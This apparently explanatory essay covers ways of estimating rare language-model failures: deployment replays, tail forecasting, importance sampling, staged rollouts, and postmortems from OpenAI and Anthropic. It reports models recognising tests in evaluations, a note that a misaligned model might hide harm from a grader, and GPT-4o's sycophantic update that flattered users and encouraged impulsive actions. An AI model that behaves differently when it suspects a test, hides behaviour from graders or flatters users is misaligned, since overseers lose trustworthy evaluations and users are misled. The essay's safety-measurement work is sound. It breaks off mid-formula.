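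There is some reason to worry about this. According to a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models start to wonder whether they are being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, both in real use and in simulations. Unexpected tool failures are also a common trigger for misalignment, according to the paper.

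Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Astra showed awareness much more often in red-team scenarios run by the evaluation company Apollo Research, in 41% to 51% of samples depending on how long it reasoned. Because of these rates and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

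## Estimating failures too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Red-teaming can find much rarer ones, but once testers stop drawing from the distribution of live queries, they can't say how often the failures they find would happen.

Suppose testers find a query that always gets a dangerous answer. Users might send queries like it thousands of times a day or once a year, and the testers would see the same answer either way.

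*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) treats estimating the probability of rare events and exploring those events as separate tasks. Finding an example can be harder than estimating the probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that turns its input into a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random.

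### Elicitation probability

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, as happened with "disregard". The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows a given bad behaviour. For a single kind of failure, it is the $f(q)$ in the formula for the failure rate.

Testing each query once reveals little about these probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

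Many requests that looked safe therefore had a low but nonzero elicitation probability. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 and one with a probability of one in a trillion will both almost certainly pass a single trial. But the first is much more likely to fail, and a forecast can use that difference even if the test contains no failures.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, use the elicitation probabilities of a small sample of queries to predict the highest one in a much larger sample. The method has five steps:

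1. Draw $m$ queries at random and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. A higher score means a higher probability, and the two logarithms spread out probabilities that are very close to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate $S$, the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, $S$ is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth highest.
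4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to the point where $S = 1/n$. The score there is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

Solving for that score and converting it back to a probability gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

On a straight line, every tenfold increase in queries raises the score by the same amount and so multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same ratio. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million ($-\ln p = 13.8$), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 ($-\ln p = 9.2$). The ratio is 9.2/13.8, or two thirds. The last three rows of the table apply the same ratio to further tenfold increases.

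| Number of queries | $-\ln p$ for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel family, $\ln S$ becomes nearly linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that elicitation scores belong to this family. They argue by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and then test the forecasts.

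The failure rate depends on all queries, including the many that are less dangerous than the worst one. In the example, averaging the elicitation probabilities along the whole line gives a failure rate of about 1.3 in a million. A million queries would therefore produce about 1.3 failures on average, with a 73% chance of at least one. The worst of those queries would have only a 6.5% chance of failing, so more than 90% of the expected failures would come from the others.

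### How well the forecasts did

In the main trial, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four Anthropic models were to respond to each query with one specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest likelihood among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The researchers compared the method with a simpler one, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The straight-line forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), and the baseline forecasts by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). The straight line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

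Although the average error was a factor of 50, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most errors involved probabilities so small that the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved.

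The method did better at predicting what share of queries would have an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six, while the baseline was off by a factor of at least 2,000.

A model can word harmful advice in many ways, so one specific sentence represents it poorly. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key word anywhere in each answer. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they excluded topics on which the model was already failing most of the time.

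The forecasts can also make red-teaming more efficient. In 223 comparisons, Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether they would find a worse query by spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or on fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

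All these tests cover far fewer queries than a popular product receives. ChatGPT received 90,000 prompts every three seconds in July 2025. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but the effect of a small error in the slope grows with every extra power of ten. If the example's line is right, about one query in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time, or one a day at that volume. If each tenfold increase multiplied $-\ln p$ by three quarters instead of two thirds, about one query in a trillion would fail that often, or one every 13 months. At 10,000 queries, the same change in slope would only halve the worst query's probability.

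### When the sample lacks the worst kind of query

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real prompts from WildChat that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic. They based each prompt's score on the probability that the reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In an example they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst score among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

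They divide the error into three parts. Chance variation among the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. A bend in the line can make the forecast too high or too low. The third part arises when a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the sample but common enough to appear after release. It is the most worrying part because it always makes the forecast too low.

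Schwarzer and Niekum built a test with this problem, in which a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially effective kind. A set of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one of them, but a sample of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none. If the sample contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully doesn't help.

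Jones and colleagues may have avoided this problem because a single model, following one set of instructions, wrote all the queries on a topic. Live traffic is much more varied. A forecast from a thousand ordinary Google searches in early 2024 would probably have missed the satire failures, as the other tests did, because none of the searches would have led to an Onion article.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This cut the average squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password test but only about 3 on the toxic prompts. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and warn that training a model to improve a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real risk.

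### Importance sampling

The straight-line forecast requires the elicitation probability of every query in the sample, and measuring a very small probability by repeating the query takes many repetitions. *Importance sampling* reduces the number needed by drawing from a distribution in which failures are more common and then correcting for the change. Similarly, a pollster who deliberately interviews ten times too many people from a small group gives each of them a tenth of the usual weight.

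Angell and colleagues apply this to a model's answers. They draw $k$ answers to one query from an altered version of the model that fails more often. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the real model gives answer $x$, let $Q(x)$ be the probability under the altered version, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

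Suppose the real model fails on a query once in 10,000 answers. Sampling 500 answers directly gives only a 5% chance of seeing a failure. If an altered version of the model fails 20% of the time, 500 samples from it contain about 100 failures. Each is on average 2,000 times as likely under the altered version as under the real model, so each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is $(100/2{,}000)/500$, or one in 10,000.

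In the paper's experiments, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about this size, and the method matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison left out queries for which 10,000 direct samples contained no failures, so it provides little evidence that the smallest estimates are accurate. The estimate can also be far too low if the real model fails in a way that the altered version rarely does. Most sets of 500 answers would then contain no example of that failure, so nothing in them would show that the estimate was too low.

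Angell and colleagues also used the method to estimate how rewording a request changes the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Some paraphrases changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the worst paraphrase. At least for requests it should refuse, a model that handles one wording may fail on another, so testers who measure one version of a query very precisely may learn little about the rest of its failure class.

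The same paper forecasts the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. But it split the paraphrases at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups. The forecast worked for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting for new requests.

This version of importance sampling requires access to the model's parameters. It also relies on a grader, and a misaligned model might hide harmful behaviour from the grader.

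### Sampling queries instead of answers

Importance sampling can also favour queries that are likely to cause failures. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate probabilities, as long as testers can calculate how much more often they try each query than users send it. Ordinary red teams don't have this ratio.

In a controlled experiment, the ratio is easy to calculate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers, with every version equally likely. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million, plain random sampling would need

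$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{10^{-5}}{(10^{-6})^2} = 10 \text{ million}$$

questions. However, the failures were concentrated in a few versions. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to reason only briefly, came when one of the fractions was 2/7. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its errors on another problem when an area was 35.

Kim and colleagues start with random versions of a problem, see which values cause failures, and try those values more often in the next round. They then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This method needed up to 156 times fewer answers than plain sampling for equally precise estimates. It also revealed differences between models that looked the same on an ordinary test. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

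The method can't start until some failures have been observed. If a round contains none, the next round samples in the same way. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure. Most of the rates they estimated precisely were between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, well above the one in 100,000 that "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, requires.

Nobody knows how often users will send a query that a tester has just invented, but a company can avoid this problem by sampling from its own logs. Suppose an automatic filter marks one conversation in 1,000 as risky, and those conversations contain 90% of all failures of a kind that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The failure rate among marked conversations is then about one in 11,000, so a replay of 200,000 of them would contain about 18 failures. Dividing that rate by 1,000, because only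 one conversation in 1,000 is marked, gives an estimate of 0.9 in 10 million, close to the true rate of 1 in 10 million. An ordinary replay of 200,000 conversations would have only a 2% chance of containing even one such failure. But the company has to know roughly what a risky conversation looks like, and the estimate leaves out every failure that the filter misses.

### Estimates from inside the model

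Wu and Hilton tested their methods on much rarer events. They used language models with only one, two or four layers, artificial inputs of randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs of a single token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities of its outputs, and chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could then use only 65,536 model runs to estimate those probabilities.

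The two importance sampling methods, which searched for inputs likely to cause the chosen output, were the most accurate. Other methods tested didn't need to find any such input. One splits the model's internal signals into two parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. This turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling.

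*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so its estimate was zero. The method of recombined signals tended to overestimate because the two parts were not independent.

The experiments are very different from testing a chat assistant. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a company worried about one particular token could block it. Dangerous behaviour also usually takes many words or several actions. They are interested in the second approach mainly because it might one day work for failures that no search can find.

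### Sequential simulation

Another way to estimate a very small probability is to break it into larger ones. If only one reply in 1,000 is extremely long, a tester can first measure how many replies are fairly long, then how many of those are very long, and so on. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea in a method they call RARETRAP. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, then

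$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

They applied it to replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power, and to replies that repeat themselves endlessly. One of the models was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a high reasoning setting:

1. They drew 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens.
2. Starting from the prompts behind those replies, they made small random changes and kept only results that still produced at least 878 tokens. In this new set of 1,000, the longest tenth had at least 1,719.
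3. They repeated the process from 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth then had at least 8,118.
4. In the last set, where every reply had at least 8,118 tokens, about 33.5% reached 20,000.

The estimated probability was $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335$, or about one in 3,000. Each new set reused the 100 most severe cases from the one before, so the calculation took 3,700 prompts in total. Direct sampling of 3,700 prompts would have produced only about one reply of that length. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting, the estimated probability was 1.3%.

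These figures don't describe what users experience, because the prompts were mostly unlike anything a person would type. Each was 40 tokens long and chosen at random with the help of a small language model. Eshra and colleagues write that readers should treat the probabilities as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some results greatly. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of a 20,000-token reply was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another.

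Some of the difference between products also came from things other than the model. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two companies' models ran on different reasoning settings, so the results shouldn't be read as a ranking.

Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within the expected range each time. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities, which direct sampling couldn't check. At those probabilities, the method also depends on whether its intermediate steps lead to the failure being estimated. Length is an ideal measure because a reply must pass 8,000 tokens to reach 20,000. It is less clear what would count as halfway to telling someone to eat rocks. If most queries get a good answer and a few get a terrible one, there may be no intermediate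 answers to guide the search.

### How many unseen kinds can be predicted

A company might also want to know how many new kinds of failure will appear once the product is in use. Statisticians call this the unseen species problem, after a question the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked in the early 1940s. Corbet had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and wanted to know how many new species he would catch in another two. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reproduces his counts of 118 species caught once, 74 caught twice, 44 caught three times, and so on.

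I. J. Good, who published the Good–Turing estimate, and George Toulmin found a simple formula for the answer in 1956. If $\Phi_i$ is the number of species seen exactly $i$ times, and the new sample is $t$ times as large as the old one, the expected number of new species is about

$$\hat U = t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \cdots$$

For another two years, $t = 1$, and the estimate is $118 - 74 + 44 - \cdots = 75$ new species. For another four years, $t = 2$, and the estimate from the same counts is 8,388, which is absurd because the counts cover only 435 species. The counts go up to species caught 15 times, and the powers of $t$ give huge weight to the species that Corbet saw most often, which have little to do with the unseen ones. If Corbet had caught one of the species in the table 15 times instead of 14, the estimate for four years would have risen by 49,152.

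Orlitsky and colleagues found a way to dampen these swings, and they proved how far any such method can reach. If the original sample has $n$ items, accurate predictions are possible for new samples up to about $\ln n$ times as large, but not much larger, unless one assumes something about the shape of the distribution. They measure the error as a share of the new sample. In the worst case, the average squared error of their method is at most about

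$$n^{-1/t}.$$

With a million items and $t = 2$, this is 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about 3% of the new sample. At $t = \ln n$ it is $1/e$, or 0.37, for any $n$. A blind guess that half of the new items will be new kinds does at least as well, with an error of at most 0.25. These values leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the predictions get worse but not exactly where they fail.

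For a sample of a million queries, $\ln n$ is about 14, so the predictions would extend to about 14 million queries, which Google receives in roughly a minute and a half. Predicting the number of new kinds in a full day of searches would take a sample of about 670 million queries, and even then we wouldn't know what those kinds are.

### What each method assumes

This limit applies to methods that must work for every possible distribution. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, shows how much further a prediction can go if the rare kinds follow a power law, as queries do under Zipf's law. If a sample contains $D$ distinct kinds, and a share $\alpha$ of them occur exactly once, the number of new kinds in a further sample $r$ times as large is about

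$$D\left[(1+r)^{\alpha} - 1\right].$$

Suppose graders check a million random answers and find 100 different causes of failure, 60 of which occur once. The estimate of $\alpha$ is then 0.6, and a day of traffic at Google's volume would reveal about 30,000 new causes. But with a sample of only 100 causes, $\alpha$ could easily be 0.5 or 0.7, which would change the prediction to about 12,000 or 79,000. If the power law doesn't hold for the rarest causes, the true number could lie outside that range.

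The other methods estimate probabilities instead of the number of kinds of failure, so the $\ln n$ limit doesn't apply to them directly. They still require some assumption or outside knowledge to estimate the probability of failures that a random sample is too small to contain.

| Method | What it needs | How it could fail in a live product |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast | A line that stays straight up to the full volume, and a sample with every important kind of query | A dangerous kind of query is missing from the sample |
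| Importance sampling of answers | An altered model that fails in the same ways as the real one | The real model has a failure that the altered one rarely shows |
| Importance sampling of queries | The true frequency of each query tested | Nobody knows how often users will send an invented query |
| Recombined internal signals | Two parts of the signal that are independent | The parts are related, so the estimate is too high |
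| Sequential simulation | A known source of prompts, and a score that rises gradually towards failure | Bad answers occur with no near misses |
| Power-law prediction | A power law that holds for the rarest kinds | A new feature creates failures that follow no earlier pattern |

A company can check some of these assumptions before release. For example, it could use 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of a million, then measure all million and check whether the trend stayed linear. If it did, the forecast for a billion would be more credible, but a kind of query that occurs once in 100 million would probably still be missing from both samples.

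## What a staged rollout can and cannot reveal

Every method so far is a way to predict how a product will behave with real users. A company can also observe this directly with a *staged rollout*, in which it gives the new version to a small fraction of users, watches for problems and increases the fraction in steps. Even 1% of Google's traffic contains more queries in a day than almost any test, including some that no tester would have thought of. But the company can learn from a failure in a rollout only if someone notices it.

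### How engineers run a staged rollout

Engineers call the first stage a *canary release*, after the birds that miners took underground because dangerous gas affected them before it affected people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance for reliability engineers, describes it as a comparison between a canary group, which gets the new version, and a control group, which keeps the old one.

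1. Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version. The chapter's example uses 5%, while live experiments in Google Search usually start at 0.1%.
2. They wait until the canary has handled a representative mix of requests. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a typical wait of a few hours to a day. Services that receive very varied queries need more traffic than those whose requests are all alike.
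3. They compare a few metrics between the two groups, perhaps a dozen at most. Google recommends the ones that best indicate problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses.
4. If the canary does clearly worse, they pause the rollout and return to the old version. Otherwise they expand it, for example to 10%, 50% and then 100% of traffic.

Engineers have to measure the new version's failure rate separately from the old version's. If the new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point, which might look like ordinary noise, but the 20% is obvious in the new version's own results.

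The groups also have to be measured at the same time. If a company replaces the old version for everyone on a Monday and compares the results with Sunday's, it can't tell whether a difference comes from the new version or from the start of the working week.

Google's chapter mostly concerns services that can detect their own errors. When a web server can't complete a request, it usually returns an error code, which software can count. But a false AI Overview arrives with the same status code as a correct one.

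### Failures that occur but go unnoticed

Suppose a new version of a search engine has a fault that produces a bad answer once in 10 million queries. A canary release that receives 1% of 13.7 billion daily queries handles 137 million a day, so the failure occurs about 14 times a day.

The company may not hear about a bad answer even when users in the canary get it. If one affected user in 1,000 reports the answer, the first report takes 73 days on average, and a week-long canary has a 91% chance of ending before anyone reports it. A larger canary shortens the wait, but on average 1,000 people still get the bad answer by the first report.

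The reporting rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the real rate depends on the failure. People enjoy sharing an absurd answer like the one about rocks, but someone who believes a plausible false answer has no reason to report it. Reports also need checking, because some are fake. In May 2024, fake screenshots implied that AI Overviews had given dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. Google said those answers had never appeared.

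Analysts can compare metrics without waiting for reports, but a fault this rare would be invisible in them. Imagine a metric with a base rate of 1%, such as the share of searches after which people immediately retype the query. After a day at 1% of traffic, its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times0.99}{137{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0000085.$$

Even if every bad answer makes someone retype the query, the fault raises the metric by only 0.0000001. The sampling error after one day is 85 times as large. Because that error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, the canary would have to run for $85^2$ days, or about 20 years, just to bring the error down to the size of the increase.

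The last column of the table shows how common a fault must be to have a 50% chance of showing up in this metric after one day. These figures hold if every failure affects the metric and analysts investigate any rise of at least two standard errors.

| Share of traffic | Failures a day from the one-in-10-million fault | Average wait for the first report | Failure rate with an even chance of detection by the metric |
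|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 2 years | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1% | 14 | 73 days | 1 in 59,000 |
| 10% | 137 | 7 days | 1 in 180,000 |
| 100% | 1,370 | 18 hours | No control group |

At full volume, a failure rate of one in 59,000 means about 230,000 failures a day. The metric would detect less than the table suggests, because most people who get a bad answer don't retype the query. Analysts who watch many metrics also need a stricter threshold, because with a dozen independent metrics, each with a 5% false alarm rate, 46% of harmless releases would trigger at least one false alarm.

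A company could find much rarer failures by running an automated grader on every answer in the canary. Suppose the grader catches all 14 failures but also wrongly flags one good answer in 100,000. People would have to review about 1,400 answers a day, which would take about 23 hours at a minute each. That is feasible, provided the grader can detect the failure.

The company could do this before any user sees the new version. In *traffic teeing*, which Google describes as an alternative to a canary, engineers copy live queries to the new version and discard its responses. This resembles OpenAI's replay of old conversations, except that the new version answers current queries with current web pages. Teeing is harder to set up than an ordinary canary, and the two versions can interfere with each other if they share stored data.

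### The case for staging

Staging works very well for common faults. Suppose the new version answers one query in 1,000 badly, and one in ten of those answers makes someone retype the query. At 1% of Google's traffic, the rise in retyped queries passes three standard errors in about an hour and a half. By then, the new version has given roughly 9,000 bad answers, compared with the 900,000 a full release would have given in the same time.

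In general, if a fault has failure rate $p$ and the new version receives a fraction $f$ of $N$ daily queries, the number of bad answers before a rollback on day $t$ is about

$$fNpt.$$

Staging reduces $f$, and often $t$ too, because the old version is still running and engineers only have to redirect traffic to it. Staging helps even with faults that metrics can't detect. If the company needs three days to act on the first report of the one-in-10-million fault, the fault causes about 40 more failures in that time at 1% of traffic, compared with 4,100 at full volume.

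Most incidents at Google begin with new software or a changed configuration, so the period just after a release needs close attention. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) reports Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents at the navigation app, including most of those that affect users. But failures in a navigation service are probably easier to detect automatically than false answers.

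### Early users and later ones

Volunteers in Search Labs tried AI Overviews for about a year before the general release. *Google unveils AI overviews in the US* dates the feature's introduction to May 2023, as part of an experiment called the Search Generative Experience.

If Reid's "billions" of uses meant 2 billion, a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses would have occurred about 200 times in the trial. If one in 1,000 failures were reported on average, there would still have been an 82% chance of no reports.

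The trial may also have included too few of the queries that caused trouble later. People had to know about Search Labs and choose to join, so the volunteers were probably more interested in technology than most Google users, and they knew they were using an experiment. AI Mode began with an even narrower group. Google developed it partly in response to requests from "power users" and first offered it to its premium AI subscribers.

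Differences between what volunteers and the public search for can distort a trial's results, however large the trial is. If a kind of query that causes failures makes up one in 10,000 searches by the public but one in a million by volunteers, the trial will contain a hundredth as many of those failures as an equally large sample of public searches.

The early users in a staged rollout may not be typical, but choosing them at random solves most of this problem. A random 1% of users should type much the same things as the other 99%, at least until the wider release changes what people type.

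### How release changes the queries

During a 1% rollout, someone who gets a ridiculous answer may post a screenshot, but 99 out of 100 people who try the same query will get the old results. After a full release, almost anyone can reproduce the answer and look for others like it, as people did with AI Overviews in May 2024.

Suppose a query that triggers a failure appears once in a billion searches. A 1% canary receives it about once a week. If the query becomes a thousand times more common after a full release, the new version receives it 13,700 times a day. That is 100,000 times as often as in the canary, because the new version also handles 100 times as much traffic.

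Publicity helps a company find faults because thousands of people start testing the product and posting what they find. The company can get some of this benefit earlier by inviting a small group to try to break the product. But a small group can't fully reproduce public testing, because what people try depends on what others have already found.

### When users prefer the worse version

A larger rollout also doesn't help if the metrics improve when the answers get worse. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

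OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new model.

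Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the worst effects and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

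A longer or larger trial with the same metrics would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update. More data reduces sampling error, but it can't correct a metric that rewards flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward when training the update, so those ratings were a poor independent check.

Splitting the update into smaller releases might not have revealed the problem either. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI suspects that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

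Google faces a similar difficulty with AI Overviews. It reported higher user satisfaction at launch and again two weeks later, when it explained the strange answers. The claim could be true, since most answers may have been good and people who believe a false answer can also be satisfied with it.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planning a trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when comparisons between user groups look good.

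### Faults that users noticed first

In August 2025, people began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs.
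- From 25 August, a misconfiguration sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
- From about the same date, a compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The routing error was in effect an accidental canary release, because at first it affected only one request in 125. That was still 80,000 times as common as the one-in-10-million fault, although some misdirected requests may not have got a noticeably worse answer. The error continued at that level for 24 days. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much worse, and at its peak, in one hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)).

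Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in Claude's quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where answers had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Because the bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints seemed contradictory. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

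The routing error also shows why a canary must cover every platform the product runs on. The error misdirected at least one message for about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On Amazon's cloud service, it never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's, it affected fewer than four in a million, so engineers watching only that service would have seen almost no misdirected requests.

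Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks users for detailed reports that helped the company isolate the bugs. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on live systems. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Such tests might have caught the compiler bug without judging the quality of Claude's answers.

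A similar series of faults affected Claude Code in March and April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | 4 March | 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent and preferred the longer waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
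| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one later evaluation |

Code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the deletion bug. It affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. A canary with too few of these sessions would also have missed it, however many ordinary requests it handled.

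The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, which Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time because overlapping changes make the signals harder to interpret. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts, with waiting periods, for any change that might make Claude less intelligent. It credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

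### How far one safe stage supports the next

If a product causes no serious failure at one stage, a company can reasonably be more confident about the next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how much more confident it can be in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022). They use self-driving cars as their example but say the argument can apply to the early deployment of any system.

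Let $P$ be the probability, judged before the rollout, that the product can never cause the failure in question. Suppose it has now handled $T$ queries without that failure, and the next stage will contain $k$ times as many. If the product does have a fault with failure rate $q$, it had a chance of $x=(1-q)^T$ of getting this far without a failure. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the next stage will also be free of failures is

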